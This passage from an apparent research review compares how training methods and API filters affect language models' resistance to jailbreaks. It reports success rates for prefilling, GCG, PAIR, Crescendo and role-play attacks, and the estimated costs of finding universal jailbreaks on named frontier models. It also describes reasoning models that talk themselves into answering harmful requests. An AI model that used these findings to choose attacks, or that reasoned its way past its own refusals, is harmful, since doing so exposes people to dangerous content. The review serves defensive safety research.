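The direction of this forecast is more reliable than the exact success rates. Across the 23 targets in the published table that were kept for the forecast, the median *k* is 1.45 and the median *b* is 1.23, which would make the person's success rates 77% and 53%. The curves also fit OpenAI's three reasoning models poorly, explaining between 29% and 47% of the variation in ASR, and these models are more like the future targets than the small open models are.

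Panfilov and colleagues point out that a human who finds a weakness while working on one request can use it on others, whereas their automated attacks started over with each request. A weaker model trained specifically to write jailbreaks could also do better than expected from its MMLU-Pro score, although such models have often transferred poorly to newer targets.

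## How training method changes refusal and resistance separately

The gap between Llama-2-13B and Vicuna-13B suggests that training after pretraining strongly affects robustness. But developers change many things at once, so comparing finished models can't show which part of the training matters. A cleaner test is to train one model in different ways and measure each version with and without attacks. The comparisons of the Munich group's checkpoints and of pairs of small models with and without preference optimisation were tests of this kind. Other researchers have done the same for methods designed to resist jailbreaks.

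### Refusal in the first few tokens

A model can refuse almost every plain harmful request and still be easy to jailbreak. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to refusal training mainly changing the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

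A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose that before safety training, a model has a 0.9 probability of starting its reply to a harmful request with a compliant opening, and a 0.9 probability of giving a harmful answer after that opening. If training cuts the first probability to 0.001 and doesn't change the second, the model answers a plain request harmfully only 0.09% of the time. But an attacker who supplies the opening still gets a harmful answer 90% of the time.

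Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training changes only the opening of a response. People who write example answers don't normally start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so there is little left to penalise.

Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to at most 1.5% of plain requests. Prefilling its answer with the first five tokens of a harmful one raised the rate to 42.1%. To teach the model to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun, researchers trained it on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training samples, the answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switched to a refusal. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after this training.

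| Attack | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG suffix, first set of requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG suffix, second set | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, first set | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings, second set | 84.3 | 1.0 |

Safety on plain requests was already close to 100%, so almost all the improvement was in safety under attack, which a test of plain requests would have missed. On ordinary harmless instructions, the model's answers beat those of an older model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before, so a large rise in refusals is unlikely.

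*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) refined this account by inserting, partway through an answer, the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and reading the model's internal activity at that point. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart there as the answer grew longer, while the ordinary tokens of the answer gave a much weaker signal. So the information that an answer is harmful is present deep into the text, even when the model keeps writing it, but its effect on the output is shallow.

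### Ordinary and staged preference training

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) started with copies of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose safety behaviour other developers had removed. They trained each copy with ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO), using about 7,400 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, and separately with a staged version of DPO.

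The staged version sorts the pairs by difficulty. A pair is easy if the untrained model's own answer resembles the safe answer more than the unsafe one. Training then goes through the easiest, middle and hardest thirds in order, adding harder pairs gradually within each. After each third, the partly trained model replaces the frozen copy that DPO measures changes against.

The table gives the average ASR for the three models, calculated from the published rates.

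| | No safety training (%) | Ordinary DPO (%) | Staged DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 84.9 | 23.5 | 9.9 |
| Prefilling | 86.3 | 45.3 | 22.6 |
| GCG suffix | 67.8 | 23.9 | 8.8 |

Each row uses different requests, so subtracting one row from another doesn't give an exact safety drop, but the changes along each row can be compared. Ordinary DPO divided the odds of a harmful answer by about 18 on plain requests, but only by about 8 under prefilling and 7 under GCG. It therefore improved safety both with and without attacks, but much more without them. Going from ordinary to staged DPO divided the odds by about 2.8 on plain requests, 2.8 under prefilling and 3.2 under GCG, an almost equal improvement with and without attacks.

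Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, the staged models also lowered the log-probability of harmful tokens by an average of 9.0, compared with 3.3 for ordinary DPO. This supports the idea that making harmful tokens less likely later in an answer helps a model resist prefilling. But the staged models were also safer on plain requests, so this may not be the only reason they resisted it better.

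Refusing more harmless requests doesn't explain the gain. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, the models refused between 0% and 1.6% after ordinary DPO and between 0% and 1.1% after staged DPO. These models had been through their developers' safety training before their refusal was removed, and the removal may not have erased all of that training, so the same method might do less for a model that had never learned to refuse.

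Differences in training can affect a model's resistance to attack with little change in its baseline score, as two intermediate recipes show. One only sorted the training pairs from easy to hard, while the other used three stages and shuffled the pairs within each. On Qwen3-8B, both versions answered about 34% of plain harmful requests. Under prefilling, the sorted version failed 59.3% of the time and the three-stage version 43.0%. Under GCG, the sorted version failed less often, at 29.4% compared with 34.3% for the three-stage version.

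### Adversarial training

To train a chat model adversarially against a suffix attack such as GCG, a developer searches for suffixes that work on the current weights, trains the model to refuse requests containing them, and repeats the search on the new weights. Mazeika and colleagues trained their GCG-resistant version of Mistral 7B this way.

Zou, Phan and colleagues compared it with the standard Mistral chat model and their own method, using nine attacks, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). The means and drops below are calculated from their results and leave out the plain requests, which their published averages include. The last row comes from 500 harmless requests that real users sent to a chatbot.

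| | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, adversarial training | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ASR (%) | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| GCG (%) | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR (%) | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Prefilling (%) | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Mean of nine attacks (%) | 78.9 | 33.4 | 10.3 | 40.9 | 4.1 |
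| Drop in safety (points) | 21.1 | 16.9 | 5.4 | 28.5 | 2.9 |
| Harmless requests refused (%) | 2.0 | 10.6 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 6.2 |

Adversarial training raised the model's baseline safety by 41 points and its attacked safety by a similar 45 points on average, but the two did not move together under individual attacks. The drop in safety under GCG, the attack used in training, went from 31 points to −9, so the trained model was safer with a GCG suffix than without one. Under PAIR, the drop grew from 12 points to 43, because the model had become much better at refusing plain requests but hardly any better at refusing the ones PAIR had rewritten.

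A tester who used only GCG would conclude that adversarial training had removed the drop, while one who used only PAIR would conclude that the training had more than tripled it. The adversarially trained model also refused five times as many harmless requests, and its score on MT-Bench, the conversation test, fell from 7.6 to 6.0. Adversarial training may not account for every difference, because the model's other fine-tuning also differed from the standard chat model's.

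### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues designed circuit breakers to work on the internal states that lead to a harmful answer, whatever prompt produced them. They used one set of harmful texts and one set of texts that the model should continue to handle normally, including harmless conversations. Training minimises:

*c*₁ × max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′)) + *c*₂ × ‖*g* − *g*′‖

Here *h* and *h*′ are the internal states of the original model and the model in training when both process harmful text, and *g* and *g*′ are their states on the normal text. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term pushes the new state away from the state that would have continued the harmful answer, and the second keeps normal behaviour unchanged. The weight *c*₁ halves during training, while *c*₂ rises from zero to the same final value. After training,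 a model that starts a harmful answer tends to switch to a refusal or incoherent text. The process took 20 minutes on one data-centre chip.

Circuit breakers improved safety both on plain requests and under the nine attacks. On Mistral, they cut the odds of a harmful answer by a factor of about 27 on plain requests and 32 under attack. On Llama, the factors were 12 and 16.

The size of Llama's improvement depends on what the attacker can do. Six of the nine attacks change only the prompt. They succeeded 18.7% of the time on the original Llama, 6 points above the direct rate. The other three, which control the start of the answer or alter the model's internal numbers, succeeded 85.5% of the time. Circuit breakers cut these rates to 2.6% and 7.2%. For a company whose users can only send messages, the drop under attack therefore shrank from about 6 points to 1, compared with 28.5 to 3 across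 all nine attacks.

None of the nine attacks was a conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a test of the Llama circuit-breaker model against an automated version of Crescendo, limited to ten turns. The scoring model counted 54.2% of the attacks as successful, only slightly fewer than on the original Llama. It sometimes made mistakes, but the researchers reproduced five successful attacks by hand. Circuit breakers therefore improved baseline safety but barely changed safety under conversational attack.

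Zou and colleagues reported that an attack that adjusts the numbers representing the input text had success rates of 9.6% on Llama and 15.7% on Mistral. With a few simple changes to the same type of attack, Schwinn (2024) reached 100% in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. Defences that do well on a fixed set of attacks have often failed when attackers adapted to them, so a drop measured on a fixed set is only a lower limit on the drop an adaptive attacker could cause.

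### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a jailbroken request as it already responds to the plain version. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested two forms of it on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from Google.

They first put harmful requests into jailbreaks such as role-play, added prefixes and suffixes, and long lists of harmless requests. They kept only the cases in which the model refused the plain version and answered the jailbroken one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. In output consistency training, the model's own refusal of the plain request becomes the target answer for the jailbroken version. In activation consistency training, the target is the model's internal activity. For text that appears at the end of both prompts, training minimises the average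 of

‖*h*(jailbroken prompt) − *h*(plain prompt)‖²

over all layers and tokens, where the activity *h* on the plain prompt comes from the model before training and stays fixed.

Each figure in the table is the average of two test sets. The harmless requests were chosen to look harmful.

| Model | ASR before (%) | ASR after output training (%) | ASR after activation training (%) | Harmless refused before (%) | After output training (%) | After activation training (%) |
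|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8 | 9.5 | 19.4 | 17.5 | 20.2 | 18.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9 | 10.5 | 19.1 | 16.2 | 18.7 | 14.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1 | 27.0 | 57.8 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 5.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0 | 14.7 | 47.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5 | 5.7 | 38.1 | 6.2 | 24.5 | 11.7 |

Output training reduced jailbreaks more than activation training did on every model. Activation training usually added few or no refusals of harmless requests, and on three of the Gemma models it slightly reduced them. The tests included only 191 harmless requests in total, so small differences could be due to chance. The jailbreak tests mixed familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks, and the jailbreak rates may be higher for unfamiliar ones alone.

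Consistency training comes closest to training directly against the drop in safety under attack. Every training example is a request that the model already refuses in plain form, so the aim is to raise safety under attack to the baseline level without changing the baseline. If a model answered a plain harmful request, the same method would teach it to answer the jailbroken version too, so Irpan and colleagues filtered those cases out.

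Irpan and colleagues didn't measure direct ASR, so we don't know whether baseline safety stayed the same. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, refusals of harmless requests rose from 6% to 25% after output training, so the model had become more likely to refuse in general and probably refused more plain harmful requests too. They note that other training settings improved safety less but also caused a smaller increase in refusals of harmless requests, and that developers normally add examples of harmless requests to limit this increase.

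### Refusing more, or telling requests apart

A model that refuses everything has perfect baseline safety, perfect safety under attack and no drop between them, so any gain in safety should be checked against how often the model refuses harmless requests. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made this check for several training methods on Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained the models on harmful conversations, attacked them with three multi-turn methods and sent them four sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Their method, X-Boundary, adds to circuit breaking a term that pushes the model's internal states for harmful requests away from those for harmless lookalikes.

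The table averages the published results over the three models. Its last column divides the odds that a model withstands an attack by the odds that it refuses a harmless request. If training raised both odds by the same factor, the model would just be refusing more of everything, and the ratio would not change.

| Training | Multi-turn ASR (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
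| None added | 50.5 | 9.9 | 9 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 16.7 | 43.3 | 7 |
| DPO | 22.4 | 26.7 | 10 |
| Circuit breakers | 10.9 | 37.2 | 14 |
| X-Boundary | 12.4 | 15.5 | 39 |

Fine-tuning on refusals cut the attack success rate (ASR) by two-thirds, but its ratio fell slightly, so a greater readiness to refuse could explain the whole reduction. It could also explain nearly all of the reduction from DPO. Lu and colleagues conclude that very high refusal rates make an ASR unreliable, and the ratios for these two methods support that conclusion. X-Boundary improved the models' ability to tell harmful from harmless requests much more than the other methods did.

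By the same calculation, adversarial training raised Mistral's ratio only from 13 to 17 in Zou and colleagues' tests, so most of its gain could also come from general caution. Averaged over the five Google models, output consistency training raised the ratio from 6 to 32, and activation training raised it to 15.

Ratios from different studies aren't comparable, because the studies used different harmless requests. Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers refused 6.2% of harmless requests from real users in one study and 34.8% of harmless requests that look harmful in the other. Lu and colleagues also trained their version on conversations, which may have helped where the original version had failed. Crescendo's success rate on Llama fell from 34% to 10%, but part of that improvement may come from the model being more cautious overall.

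### Reasoning training that undoes refusal

Training on harmless examples can also lower baseline safety. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested nine open models that developers had trained to reason at length before answering, mostly on mathematics, science or code. Before this training, the models answered fewer than 5% of 313 plain harmful requests. Afterwards, they answered between 60% and 95%. One of them, s1.1-7B, was trained on only 1,000 examples. The judge counted an answer as harmful if it contained even one useful detail, which raises the rates, but it applied the same standard before and after training.

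The models could still recognise harm. When asked to classify the same requests, they labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. Often, a model's reasoning identified a request as harmful but then justified answering it, for instance by assuming that the user was a security professional. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking and found it in roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, so it explains only part of the change.

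They also tested whether these sentences cause the harmful answers. When they regenerated a self-jailbreaking sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, its effect on the model's internal signals for compliance and perceived harm disappeared. The model refused more often when they strengthened the perceived-harm signal after a self-jailbreaking sentence.

Yong and Bach didn't attack the original models, so their results can't show directly whether safety under attack fell along with baseline safety. It probably did, but by less than baseline safety. In Niloy and Rahaman's tests, Qwen2.5-7B, the starting point for s1.1-7B, had a direct ASR of 4% and an average ASR of 35.5% under attack. After reasoning training, s1.1-7B had a direct ASR of 80.2% and an average of 88.7% under three attacks. The attacks and judges differ, but on these figures the increase in ASR under attack would have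 shrunk from about 31 points to about 8 as the model became far less safe.

To repair the damage, Yong and Bach trained the models again on the original training data plus 50 examples of reasoning that ends in a refusal. The table shows the results for two models, with attacked ASR averaged over the same three attacks.

| Model | Direct ASR (%) | Attacked ASR (%) | Drop in safety (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
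| s1.1-7B | 80.2 | 88.7 | 8.5 |
| s1.1-7B with safety examples | 4.9 | 15.2 | 10.3 |
| Llama reasoning model | 81.7 | 90.1 | 8.4 |
| Llama reasoning model with safety examples | 8.1 | 16.1 | 8.0 |

Here baseline and attacked safety moved together, each by more than 70 points, and the drop from one to the other hardly changed. The drop alone therefore doesn't distinguish the repaired models from the damaged ones. Yong and Bach don't report a refusal rate for harmless requests, so some of the repair may be extra caution, although s1.1-7B kept its scores on science and mathematics tests.

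Training on 1,000 safety examples of the same kind instead of 50 lowered the Llama model's ASR only slightly, from 8.1% to 7.8% on direct requests and from 24.6% to 21.4% on a separate collection of jailbreaks. A model trained with a reinforcement learning method called DAPO had a lower ASR than either on direct requests, at 3.2%, but a higher one on the jailbreaks, at 27.1%.

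## Closed frontier models in 2026: single prompts, conversations and cost to break

Most of the models discussed so far are open, so testers could download and run them without outside protection. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI keep their leading models closed and sell access through an API, which lets other software send prompts and receive answers. An attacker can't use a closed model's weights to search for a suffix, and the company can put filters around the model. Two tests from 2026 compare closed models under attack. Cisco measured how often jailbreaks succeed, and the research non-profit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would spend to find one that works reliably.

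### Cisco's single prompts and conversations

In a report from May 2026, Cisco tested 15 closed models from five companies. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and about 466 adaptive multi-turn attacks (6,986 in total). The table lists the models by their ASR in conversations.

| Model | ASR, single prompts (%) | ASR, conversations (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.15 | 88.30 | 54.15 |
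| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 | 55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 23.98 | 43.47 | 19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91 | 30.85 | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 | 21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74 | 23.50 | 18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6 | 16.20 | 12.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2 to 3.6 | 13.53 | 9.9 to 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 to 3.6 | 13.36 | 9.7 to 11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 2.6 | 12.97 | about 10.3 |
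| GPT-5.4 Nano | about 9.6 | 12.61 | about 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | about 9.6 | 12.18 | about 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 | 8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 | −26.16 |

The single-prompt rate for Opus 4.6 comes from SiliconANGLE (2026). The three approximate rates come from scores on Cisco's public leaderboard, quoted by Shvartsman in *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard* (2026). The leaderboard's combined score averages a model's safety on single prompts and in conversations. Sonnet 4.5 had a combined score of 92.2 and was safe in 87.03% of conversational attacks, so it must have been safe on about 97.4% of single prompts. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, Cisco's text gives only the range for all the Claude models.

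Across the 15 models, the two rates have a rank correlation of about 0.5, just short of statistical significance. For the nine models whose rates both appear in the text of Cisco's report, the correlation is 0.40. Without Nova 2 Lite, which was among the weaker models on single prompts but the safest in conversations, the correlation across the remaining 14 models rises to about 0.7.

The correlation is close to zero among the nine models that failed on fewer than 10% of single prompts, which are probably the ones that buyers who care about safety would look at first. Sampling error explains some of this. With 466 attacks, a rate of 13% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, so the order of most models between 11% and 16% is uncertain.

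Sampling error can't explain the reversal within the GPT-5.4 family, though. The full GPT-5.4 failed on less than a third as many single prompts as its Mini and Nano versions, but on twice as many conversational attacks. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the small open models they tested, where more capable models refused more plain requests but did worse under Crescendo. Perhaps the full GPT-5.4 fails more conversational attacks because it is better at following a long manipulative conversation, but Cisco did not test this. The Claude models show no clear similar trend.

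Success rates varied much less between the five conversational strategies than between models. Averaged over the models, they ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. Under each strategy, the safest and weakest models differed by 80 to 89 points. This suggests that, within this attack set, robustness is mostly a property of the model. But all five strategies rely on persuasion in ordinary language, and Wang and colleagues' results for suffix attacks suggested the same thing until other kinds of attack were added to the comparison.

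Cisco recommends that companies review any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points in either direction. This rule flags eight of the 15 models, including Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest ASR in conversations. It doesn't flag Claude Opus 4.6, which failed twice as often in conversations as Nova 2 Lite. A large gap is worth investigating, but the rule doesn't identify the models that are least safe under attack.

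### Why the change is not a safety drop

The single prompts in Cisco's study were not plain requests, so the third column of its results does not measure the safety drop. Cisco's researchers chose the prompts partly because they had high success rates as attacks. In August 2026, the Cisco leaderboard listed 55 procedures for single prompts, and only one of them was a direct question. The study is good evidence that resistance to single-message jailbreaks doesn't reliably predict resistance to conversational ones, but it doesn't show how well refusal of plain requests predicts either.

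Cisco's two tests also used different requests, whereas MLCommons used the same requests in both of its tests. A model could therefore score worse in Cisco's conversations because they covered subjects it handles badly. The subject clearly matters, since conversational attacks about murder succeeded 61% of the time across the 15 models and those about bomb threats 4%. These figures come from only 75 and 54 attacks respectively, and Cisco warns that they reflect its choice of prompts, not real-world risk.

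Cisco's report doesn't give error rates for its labelling of answers. If the labelling was less accurate on long conversations than on single answers, some of the change in ASR could be an artefact of labelling errors, as the MLCommons figures showed.

Cisco sells a product for protecting AI systems and says the study's findings are meant to inform that product. In its summary of the study, Cisco concludes that security has to move outside the model, to measures such as runtime guardrails and monitoring. Cisco benefits commercially if buyers believe that no model is safe without extra protection, though this doesn't make the measurements wrong.

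Conversational attacks succeeded more often than single prompts against most of the closed models, but not all of them. The ratio of conversational to single-prompt success rates ranged from 9.0 for GPT-5.4 to 0.23 for Nova 2 Lite. An earlier Cisco study of eight open models had found that conversational attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

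Cisco's clearest comparison within one model is between xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning before it answers. Turning reasoning on lowered the ASR from 88.30% to 43.47% in conversations and from 34.15% to 23.98% on single prompts.

Reasoning cut the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 9.8 in conversations and 1.6 on single prompts. A developer who tested only single prompts would have missed the larger improvement. Reasoning may help more in conversations because the model can detect when a series of harmless-looking messages is leading to a harmful request, but Cisco didn't examine the reasoning to check.

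Cisco's comparison of one pair of settings can't show how much reasoning helps in general. It also doesn't conflict with Yong and Bach's finding that reasoning training can undo refusal, because they studied training without safety examples, while Cisco switched reasoning on and off in a finished product.

The Grok result also means that the robustness of "Grok 4.1 Fast" depends on whether reasoning is on. A company that turns reasoning off to save time or money gets a much less safe system under the same name. Cisco says it knows of no public benchmark or model documentation that reports differences of this size between settings.

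### What a reusable jailbreak costs

FAR.AI's test, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), includes plain requests, which Cisco's test lacks. It uses 360 harmful requests about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Half state a harmful purpose openly. The other half are technical and don't state a purpose, but experts or model reviewers had judged that the information would mainly be useful for causing harm.

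Timm and colleagues sent every plain request ten times to each of four models and counted the request as answered if any of the ten responses was harmful. They then tested 1,000 jailbreaks drawn at random from a large pool of publicly known techniques, and another 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of the five subject areas. An attacker who finds one can reuse it on new requests.

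| Model | Plain requests answered, of 360 | Universal jailbreaks, of 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks, of 500 chosen | Average cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The model that answered the most plain harmful requests was also the cheapest to break. But these baselines did not predict how differently GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro would hold up under attack. Both answered the same share of plain harmful requests, yet nearly half of the chosen jailbreaks were universal on Gemini and none were on Sol.

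Refusal and cost are even less connected in the results for separate subjects. The next table covers the two models that Timm and colleagues broke. Its costs come from a second method, which assumes the attacker tries each jailbreak on eight requests and tests only the promising jailbreaks further.

| Subject | Grok 4.5: plain requests answered, of 72 | Grok 4.5: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: plain requests answered, of 72 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost |
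|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 0 | $102 | 0 | $307 |
| Biological | 1 | over $14,200 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 7 | $136 | 0 | $393 |
| Explosives | 4 | $164 | 1 | $316 |
| Cyber | 3 | $206 | 0 | $581 |

Grok 4.5 refused every plain chemistry request all ten times it was asked, yet chemistry was the cheapest subject in which to break it. Biology was the only subject in which it had no universal jailbreak, even though it answered one plain request there. Across the ten combinations of model and subject, answering more plain requests tended to go with a lower cost to break, but the rank correlation was only about 0.4.

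A sample of attacks predicted the success of other attacks much better. Across the same ten combinations, the average success rates of the random and the chosen jailbreaks had a rank correlation of 0.93. The tester's experience made the attacks stronger but didn't change which combinations were weak. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' finding that a few tries with an attack can forecast the result of many more. But both sets of jailbreaks came from the same pool of techniques, so the correlation doesn't show that either set would predict a different kind of attack.

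### How far to trust the prices

Timm and colleagues calculated the $58 for Grok 4.5 by dividing their spending on random jailbreaks by the number of universal ones they found. They found 63, which implies a total of about $3,650. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 as the cost for cyberattacks on the same model. The second method gives $206, partly because it counts near-identical jailbreaks as less than one discovery each and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. An attacker who skipped the cheap first test would spend $954. The dollar amounts depend heavily on the assumed attacker, but by every method Grok is the cheapest of the four models to break and Gemini the next cheapest.

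All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay.

The $14,200 figure is the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak if about 0.3% of jailbreaks are universal, which is roughly the highest plausible share when a random sample of 1,000 contains none. The real cost could be far higher, or there may be no universal jailbreak in the pool. The same figure applies wherever the search found nothing, so it can't be used to judge whether Fable 5 is more robust than Sol.

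It also applies only to this kind of search. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which they note can be particularly effective against the most robust models, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor" and cautions that a good result doesn't show a model is safe.

The 75% threshold also hides some weaknesses. A model on which hundreds of jailbreaks worked 60% of the time would have no universal jailbreaks and would appear as secure as one on which nothing worked. An attacker who needs an answer to one particular request might not care whether a jailbreak is universal.

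Errors by the judge probably made the weak models look slightly better than they are. Timm and colleagues compared their automatic judge with human labels on 600 answers. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that were not jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were. At those rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The miss rate must have been lower for the strongest jailbreaks, because otherwise the search could hardly have found 385 universal ones on Grok. Missed successes are less of a concern for the most robust models, since the human labellers found no successful jailbreaks in 200 randomly chosen attempts on earlier Claude and GPT models.

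Cisco and FAR.AI used different attacks, requests and model versions, but both found Google's and xAI's models much easier to break than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. This may be because each company keeps its approach to safety from one release to the next. In FAR.AI's test, the plain requests could not separate Sol from Gemini, but knowing the developer would have. Four companies are too few to establish a rule, and a developer can change its approach. For example, the chosen jailbreaks included ten that were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, but none on Grok 4.5 a few weeks later.

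### Filters around the model

A closed system's baseline includes the effects of filters and monitors as well as the model's own refusals. An input filter can block a request before it reaches the model, and an output filter can block an answer before it reaches the user. Other monitors check the model's reasoning or its internal activity as it writes. A harmful answer reaches the user only if the request passes the input filter, the model complies, and the answer passes the output filter.

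Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of plain requests and 60% of jailbroken ones. The table shows what happens when its developer adds one of two hypothetical filter systems.

| System | Violating, plain requests (%) | Violating, under attack (%) | Drop in safety (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2 | 60 | 58 |
| With filters that stop 95% of harmful exchanges in both conditions | 0.1 | 3 | 2.9 |
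| With filters that stop 95% on plain requests and 20% under attack | 0.1 | 48 | 47.9 |

Both filtered systems contain the same model and have a baseline of 99.9%, so the difference in how far they drop depends entirely on how well their filters handle disguised text. A test of plain requests can't measure that, however many requests it includes.

Timm and colleagues recorded how often each company's API rejected a plain request before the model produced anything. For Fable 5, the rate was 100% in every subject. Anthropic's filters therefore produced its perfect baseline, and we can't tell from it how often the model itself would have refused. The filters may also account for much of its resistance to jailbreaks.

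The other three models' APIs also filtered biology heavily, rejecting 81% to 100% of plain requests. Biology was the only subject in which none of the four models had a universal jailbreak, which suggests that the filters caught disguised requests too. But blocking many plain requests doesn't guarantee that disguised ones will be caught. On Grok 4.5, the API rejected 39% of plain chemical requests, and chemistry was still the cheapest subject to break.

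GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a system can be robust even if it rejects few requests before the model answers. Its API rejected fewer than 3% of plain chemical requests, yet Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for chemistry. The protection must have come from the model's refusals, checks on its answers, or both, but a test through the API can't separate them.

Timm and colleagues recommend several independent layers of defense, so a prompt that gets past one may still be stopped by the next. They advise developers to build filters that decode common encodings and check the whole conversation, since an attacker may spread a harmful aim over several messages. The layers help most when they fail on different prompts. If disguised prompts that get past the model usually get past the filter too, adding the filter will improve safety on plain harmful requests more than safety under attack.

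They don't report how often the four systems reject harmless questions. A filter that blocked every message about chemistry would look perfect in their test but be useless to a chemist. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of Fable 5's result comes from detecting harm and how much from caution about whole subjects.

Filters complicate Cisco's results as well. Cisco says it added no guardrails, but Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, who introduced its leaderboard, acknowledge that some cloud providers have built-in filters that customers can't turn off. Some of the differences between models may therefore come from the services that host them. How a model is deployed can also matter without any filter. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests released with it, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where a system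 prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt.

### When every baseline is close to 100%

None of the four models FAR.AI tested answered any of the 180 requests that stated a harmful purpose, even with ten tries at each, or 7,200 attempts in total. Yet the cost to break these models ranged from $58 to more than $14,200. The 17 plain requests that at least one model answered were all technical.

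Asking the models to classify requests as harmful or safe didn't distinguish between them any better. Timm and colleagues had each model classify all 360 requests and counted a blocked attempt as "harmful". Only one of the 1,440 classifications was "safe". A failure to recognise the plain requests as harmful therefore doesn't explain why Grok and Gemini failed under attack.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) reports that the model responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that violate Anthropic's policies. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 99.78%, which leaves little room for improvement. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, called the test saturated and argued that the rate of refusing harmless requests had become the more important measure.

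Scores this high can still differ by more than chance if the test is large enough. Anthropic gives a margin of error of 0.29 points for Opus 4.1, much smaller than the one-point gap between it and Opus 4.5. But at 99.78%, only about one answer in 450 counts as a failure, and a few ambiguous requests or mistakes by the judge could account for many of those failures.

We can compare Anthropic's baseline with Cisco's results under attack for two Claude models. The baseline for Opus 4.6 comes from *Section 8*, an outside summary of a later Anthropic system card.

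| Model | Violating, plain requests (%) | Cisco, single prompts (%) | Cisco, conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 0.8 | 3.6 | 16.20 |

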